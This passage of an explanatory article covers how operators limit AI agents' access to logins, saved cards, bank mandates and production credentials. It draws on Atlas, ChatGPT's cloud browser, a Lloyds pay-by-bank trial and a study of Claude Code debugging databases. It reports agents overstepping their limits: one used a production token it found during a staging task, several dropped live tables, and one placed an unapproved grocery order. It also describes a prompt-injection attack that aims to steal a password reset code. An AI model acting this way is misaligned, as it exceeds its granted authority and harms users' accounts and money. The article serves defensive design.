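A new, separate profile has no logged-in accounts or saved cards, just like logged-out mode. But after a few months of errands, it may hold the user's grocery account, an airline account and a card or two, and the operator may no longer think of it as a limit.

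Turning off one-click ordering and removing saved cards also affect the customer's own shopping if the shop keeps one set of preferences for the account. Someone who buys groceries there every week may well add the card again after two weeks, and the agent can then use it too.

Expiry helps most with old credentials that nobody remembers. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would not have worked if it had already expired. But an agent can still make a mistake during its task with a token that lasts only an hour.

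An agent that never holds the credential is safer still. GoCardless, a payments company, describes its charity donation agent in *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026). When the donor has to enter bank details, the agent opens a secure form in the chat. The form receives a short-lived token that covers one donor's session, and the agent receives only updates such as "payer confirmed".

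### How OpenAI limited the agent in Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Macs on 21 October 2025. In logged-in mode, its agent could use any site where the user had already signed in. In logged-out mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no pre-existing cookies and had no access to the user's accounts without specific approval.

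Once the user approved a sign-in at a shop, though, the agent could also use the card stored there.

In both modes, the agent also couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs. It paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching, but probably not on most shopping sites. Operator had a similar watch mode, which evidently didn't cover Instacart when Operator bought the eggs.

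At launch, the agent also could not access saved passwords or use autofill data, according to help text quoted in Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. The person using the browser could use autofill, since Atlas could save payment cards on the computer and fill them in at checkout, as OpenAI's *Browsing the web with ChatGPT Atlas* explains. The limit on the agent did not affect cards stored by merchants. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) suggested asking the agent to fill a grocery cart for a dinner party and order the food to the house. With a logged-in grocery account and a card on file, that order would not need autofill.

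Atlas let users control access site by site with a switch in the address bar that hid a page from ChatGPT, but they had to remember to use it. The products that came afterwards ask users for approval at each new website.

#### What still applies

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. The agent's functions moved to other products, including a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer.

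The cloud browser started with much stricter limits than Atlas. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described an agent restricted to public pages. The agent could not accept passwords, use autofill, sign in or pay, and the task stopped if a site required any of these. By November, the updated version described a browser that can do tasks on signed-in sites. The user types the password into a secure form that the model can't see, and the login lasts for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

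| Control in Atlas | Nearest equivalent in November 2026 | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | The cloud browser doesn't use the user's own cookies | It keeps its own logins between tasks |
| No saved passwords or autofill | The cloud browser doesn't use passwords saved on the user's device | The desktop app's browser supports autofill and password management |
| A switch that hides a page | A request for permission at each new website | The agent asks by default |
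| A pause on financial sites | A request in the chat before a payment or another action that is hard to reverse | The user doesn't have to be watching |

The persistent login is convenient. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac. But someone who approves a sign-in for one question about an electricity bill also leaves the agent with access to the account the following week. Notebookcheck points out that a stolen session cookie can open an account without the password or second factor, and the agent's session cookie is on a computer the user can't see.

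### How other current agents compare

Atlas offered this choice in one menu, but users now make it partly by choosing between products. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says users can pick the desktop app's own browser or their regular Chrome. The table also includes Anthropic's Cowork browser and Muse, a shopping agent that Meta launched in Britain on 24 November 2026 (Media Drum World, *Meta’s Muse AI shopper*, 2026).

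| Agent | Logins it starts with | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Its own, from earlier tasks | Approval for each new site, and again before payments |
| ChatGPT desktop browser | Its own | Approval for each new site |
| OpenAI's Chrome extension | Those in the user's Chrome profile | Approval for each new site, with lists of allowed and blocked sites |
| Anthropic's Cowork browser | None from the user's browser | The user decides what to share |
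| Meta's Muse | Retail accounts that the user links | Approval before a purchase |

Site approval is a coarse limit because it applies to a whole web address. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the approval prompt names the host, such as example.com. A user who allows a shop so that the agent can read reviews has also let it reach the order button and the payment settings, though the agent should still ask before it pays. The host also doesn't identify which account is signed in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to review the active account before they let the agent continue, which is good advice for anyone who uses several accounts on one site, such as a bookkeeper with two clients.

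These products also let users remove the limit. The Chrome extension has a setting that lets it use any website without asking, which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk. The cloud browser has a similar setting, which OpenAI doesn't recommend.

### Spending caps at the bank

A bank can enforce a cap without knowing anything about the agent. In November 2026 an agent run by the pizza chain Papa John's paid for nine mini margherita pizzas from a customer's account at Lloyds Bank. The payment company TrueLayer built the link between them, and the trial took place in a testing programme of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* explains how the payment worked:

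1. The customer set up a mandate, a standing permission to take payments, in the Lloyds app and chose the spending limits.
2. The agent requested a payment. It never had the customer's password.
3. The bank compared the amount with the limits. It would have declined anything above them.

The customer could cancel the mandate at any time, through the bank or the merchant. The trial consisted of a single order, and TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* reports that people confirmed it before the agent paid, so the trial tested the payment method more than the agent's judgement.

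Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) reports that the trial was the first time an agent used Lloyds' system for variable recurring payments, which let a company take different amounts under one permission. TrueLayer also calls it the first time an agent paid a UK retailer this way. GoCardless (2026) had announced an agent-led bank payment two months earlier, but that was a charity donation by Direct Debit. Customers may soon meet such caps without using an agent, because a UK scheme for these payments launched in June 2026 with limits on the amount and on how long the permission lasts (rules summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative*, 2026).

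A spending cap limits the total but doesn't check whether the order is right. If the agent orders nine anchovy pizzas by mistake and the price is within the limit, the bank still pays. It is also hard to choose the right cap. A limit of $40 per order would have allowed Fowler's $31.43 egg order, while a limit of $25 would have blocked it but also blocked most people's weekly grocery shopping.

Monthly caps also renew. With a limit of £100 per calendar month, an agent that keeps repeating a mistake could spend £100 on 31 October and another £100 the next day. If nobody noticed for six months, the loss would reach £600.

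#### Caps and dispute rights

The low-balance account that Aaron Painter suggested for agents may lack rights that come with a credit card. In the UK, a law called Section 75 protects credit card purchases of between £100 and £30,000. Card customers can also ask for a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment. Media Drum World reports that the consumer group Which? doesn't yet know whether either protection covers purchases made through an AI platform, though it still recommends using a credit card where possible.

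Losing Section 75 protection may matter little for small purchases, since an account with £80 in it can't buy anything Section 75 would have covered. It matters more if the customer puts £600 in the account so the agent can buy a laptop, and the shop turns out to be fake.

Buyers who pay straight from a bank account can also lose the right to a chargeback. In Finextra's *TrueLayer scores Pay by Bank deal with Papa Johns*, a manager at the pizza chain lists "eliminating chargebacks" among the system's benefits, which helps the merchant. TrueLayer's chief executive has said that existing buyer protection rules would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product. Visa (2025) promises card-level protections on its own version of variable recurring payments, so buyers' rights depend on the scheme as well as the type of account.

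A capped credit card avoids much of this trade-off. Visa is linking its cards to ChatGPT with spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*. Jack Forestell, Visa's head of product and strategy, said the company would judge disputes as usual, by whether the customer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. He conceded that this might change if both did their part and "something happened in the middle". An agent misreading a request is such a case. Visa says it is changing the data it collects to prevent the problem.

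### Why limits work when the agent is wrong

A bank's spending cap applies even when the agent doesn't recognise that a click will place an order and so doesn't ask first. Similarly, an account with only a viewer role on Google Cloud can't delete a project, whether the agent misread the project's name or obeyed a hostile web page.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes this argument for software work. She concludes that the damage an agent can do follows from its "effective capabilities", and that a warning in the prompt "removes none of them". Her book-length review draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 records from practitioners, 29 benchmark records and 17 cases from systems she ran herself, from which she compiled 193 recommended practices and 13 leads for further research.

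That is nearly true by definition, so it doesn't need much data. It also can't be used to estimate how often an agent will misuse a capability. Jarmak acknowledges that her review is not exhaustive and that the strength of its evidence varies by topic. She thinks engineers can reasonably add controls before anyone knows how common a failure is. That seems right for deletions of live data, where nobody has a failure rate.

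Jarmak calls a gate effective only if a reviewer's rejection changes what the agent can do next. Logging the rejection is not enough if the agent can still run the command. By that test, an instruction to ask before buying is not a gate, because it works only if the agent decides to ask.

In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) draw on 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming. They found that risk increases with an agent's authority, yet most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on authority as an unsolved research problem. OpenAI also warned at the launch of Atlas that its safeguards "will not stop every attack", and recommended logged-out mode as one way for users to reduce their exposure.

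Limits needn't be permanent. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, always keeping a minimum of human approval, and not treating success in one class as evidence about another. Suppose an agent has placed 60 grocery orders without a mistake. Its true error rate could still be about 5 per cent. If each order is capped at £60, the average loss at that rate would be under £3 per order. An operator might accept that for groceries, but the 60 orders wouldn't justify letting the agent book flights.

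### Limits that another credential undoes

An agent's power is the sum of everything it can reach. If E₁ is the set of effects one credential allows, E₂ the set for a second, and so on, the agent can cause

E = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ E₃ ∪ …

Restricting one credential prevents an action only if no other credential available to the agent allows it. In the PocketOS case, an agent working on a staging task found a token that worked in production. In the shopping case that HUMAN Security described, blocking the cards still left the loyalty points available.

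People easily overlook that access to email can give an agent access to other accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives an example of an attack that uses a malicious comment to try to make the agent fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile site. An agent could also use such a code itself, so if a user signs it out of a shop but leaves it signed in to email, it may still be able to get back into the shop account. The same is true if the agent stays signed in to a Google account and the shop offers "Sign in with Google".

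Before limiting access to any one item, the operator should list what the agent can reach: open sessions, passwords saved in the browser, keys in configuration files, and logins that can reset other logins. It is then worth testing that the allowed action succeeds and that the forbidden one fails when somebody tries it on something disposable.

Operators also need to protect backups. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same access covered both the live data and the recovery copy. She recommends keeping the means of recovery where a failure of the main system can't affect it. Operators need this separation even if they give the agent a read-only role, because they may have missed a credential that allows more.

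### What limits cost the user

A strict limit can rule out the tasks that people most want to hand over. OpenAI's November examples for the cloud browser include comparing plans in the user's utility account and reconciling invoices in accounting software. The July rules would have blocked both tasks. Those rules lasted only four months, though OpenAI had described them as applying "at launch", so it may always have meant to relax them.

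Getting past a limit legitimately also takes effort. The MacStories reviewer sometimes had to take over the cloud browser by hand and found the screen frozen or the login panel missing. People who often run into such problems may switch to the Chrome extension, where they are already signed in to everything. OpenAI's desktop browser may suggest Chrome when the extension can use an existing session.

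People also tire of approving each action. Visa expects most early purchases to include a notification that the customer must approve. "Now, imagine you do that a thousand times", Forestell said, before describing an agent that offers to stop checking. The three developers whose agents dropped live database tables had already turned off approval prompts because the prompts interrupted their work.

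#### Users who choose the wrong mode

Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* objects to leaving the decision with users, arguing that most don't know enough about the risks to choose well. In Atlas, whichever mode a user first selected became the default for later tasks. Someone who chose logged-in mode once to have the agent sort some email would probably keep using it to look up recipes, while the agent could still access their email account.

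The researchers don't report how many users chose each mode, so this is a plausible prediction rather than a finding. There is a little evidence that people lose track of modes in Atlas, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes* describe a change meant to stop users accidentally sending ordinary chat messages to the agent. Choosing the wrong login mode is a different mistake, but a user who doesn't notice that the agent is on is unlikely to have thought about its logins.

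Zenity Labs still tells people to avoid logged-in mode, so its complaint is about who sets the limit and what happens if nobody does. A product could start every task signed out and ask the user each time a login is necessary. This would annoy some users, who would then press for the rule to be relaxed.

### An agent that couldn't see the database

Limits on reading have a less obvious drawback. An agent that can't see what is happening in a system has to guess, and it may act on the guess. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed Claude Code as it investigated eight database incidents over ten days in a system that sent marketing messages by WhatsApp, text and email for a large technology company. Pinto, who worked at the company, directed the agent himself and afterwards compared the transcripts of its sessions with the records of code changes and releases.

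The agent could read and change the code and run tests on a local copy. It had much less access in production, where it could search only some of the logs. It could write database queries, but a person had to run them through a read-only connection. It could look at the cluster of computers, but couldn't restart anything or run commands inside the database.

Five of the incidents depended on concurrency, meaning that they occurred only when many processes were using the database at once. In all five, the agent began with a wrong explanation. Pinto classified each incident by what the agent had lacked:

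| What held the agent back | Incidents | Began with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the access it had | 3 | 0 |
| Missing access only | 1 | 1 |
| Missing access and a reasoning error | 4 | 4 |
| A reasoning error only | 0 | – |

In the incident where access was the only problem, the agent needed to know which process was holding a lock, the mechanism that stops two processes from changing the same row at once. Its read access was too narrow to query the live locks, so it wrote a probe into the application. The team then released the new version to production to get information that the agent could have read directly with broader access.

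Two other incidents involved problems that a shopping agent might also face. In one, the agent started by investigating a trial copy and had to switch to production. In the other, two processes were blocking each other, and the error report that should have identified them was cut off. The complete report was in the database server's log, which the agent couldn't open.

The agent found a cause in all eight incidents, and seven ended with a fix that held. In the eighth, the team eased the symptom and put off the full repair. The work required 22 code changes and extra releases, and each release took about twelve minutes. In one investigation, the agent worked through six wrong explanations before it found the right setting.

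#### How far the study supports wider access

Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more often than reasoning did. But the match between missing access and wrong explanations is partly built into his method. He counted an incident as having sufficient access if the agent gave no wrong explanation, so an incident that the agent solved first time despite poor access couldn't appear as an exception. Concurrency faults are also harder for anyone to diagnose.

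Pinto himself gives most of the other reasons for caution. The one person who classified the incidents had taken part in them. All eight incidents came from one system, much of it first written by another AI agent. About 79 per cent of the model calls went to an open-weight DeepSeek model and 17 per cent to Claude Opus, and Pinto didn't trace the wrong explanations to either one. A stronger model might have avoided some of them. In the investigation with six wrong explanations, the setting that mattered was in files the agent could already read.

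A better test would replay the same incidents with and without a live view of the locks, using the same model each time. Pinto suggests a controlled replay as future work.

Even so, the lock incident is an example of a limit that backfired, and it shows which kind of access to widen. Pinto proposes a read-only service that records every query and lets the agent see locks, query plans and the state of individual rows, instead of giving the agent database passwords. This is compatible with Jarmak's argument because it doesn't let the agent change anything more. The agent could leak more, though, so the service would have to leave out customers' personal details where it can.

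Shopping has a smaller version of the same problem. A signed-out agent may report that the kettle costs £39 with delivery when the user's membership makes delivery free. The answer is wrong, but nobody has paid anything. The agent also can't see the payment settings while signed out, so it can't check whether "Buy now" would place an order in the user's account.

### Browsing signed out and signing in to buy

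Most of a shopping task doesn't need an account. An operator can give the agent wide freedom for that part and save the login for the end. With the kettle, it might work like this:

1. The agent browses with no logins, compares kettles and chooses one.
2. It gives the user the shop's address, the model and the price.
3. The user approves a purchase of up to £40 and signs in to that one shop, where the account pays with a card capped at £40.
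4. The agent starts a new conversation that contains only the approved details. It checks the ordering settings, the basket and the total.
5. If the total is £40 or less and the basket is right, it places the order.
6. The user signs the agent out and clears the shop's cookies.

The agent's checks still matter at step 4, because the basket may contain a toaster left over from last month and the first price may have left out delivery. If the agent misreads £340 as £34, the cap makes the bank decline the payment. But a £38 order for the wrong kettle would be under the cap, so the agent has to catch that mistake itself.

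Starting a new conversation at step 4 guards against instructions that the agent picked up while browsing. A hostile page can do little to a signed-out agent, but its text would still be in the conversation after the agent signed in. The user should check the shop's address before typing a password, because a fake shop can pass through steps 1 and 2 as easily as a real one.

A login that lasts ten minutes instead of two weeks gives the agent access for about one two-thousandth of the time. The risk doesn't fall by as much, since those ten minutes include the purchase, but next week's unrelated task can no longer start in an account with a saved card. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, somebody has to remember step 6, or the login stays until it expires. Signing out doesn't cancel a standing order or free trial that the agent started while signed in.

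Administrative work can follow the same order. An agent with a read-only role investigates, writes the exact command and uses a dry run to show what it would change. Once a person approves the command, it runs under a separate credential that covers only that project and expires after a few minutes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* advised companies to begin trials with non-sensitive test data and no production credentials. That is a sensible start, but it doesn't cover the live faults that Pinto's agent had to diagnose. For those, the investigating account needs broad read access to production, or the person will be approving a command based on the agent's guess.
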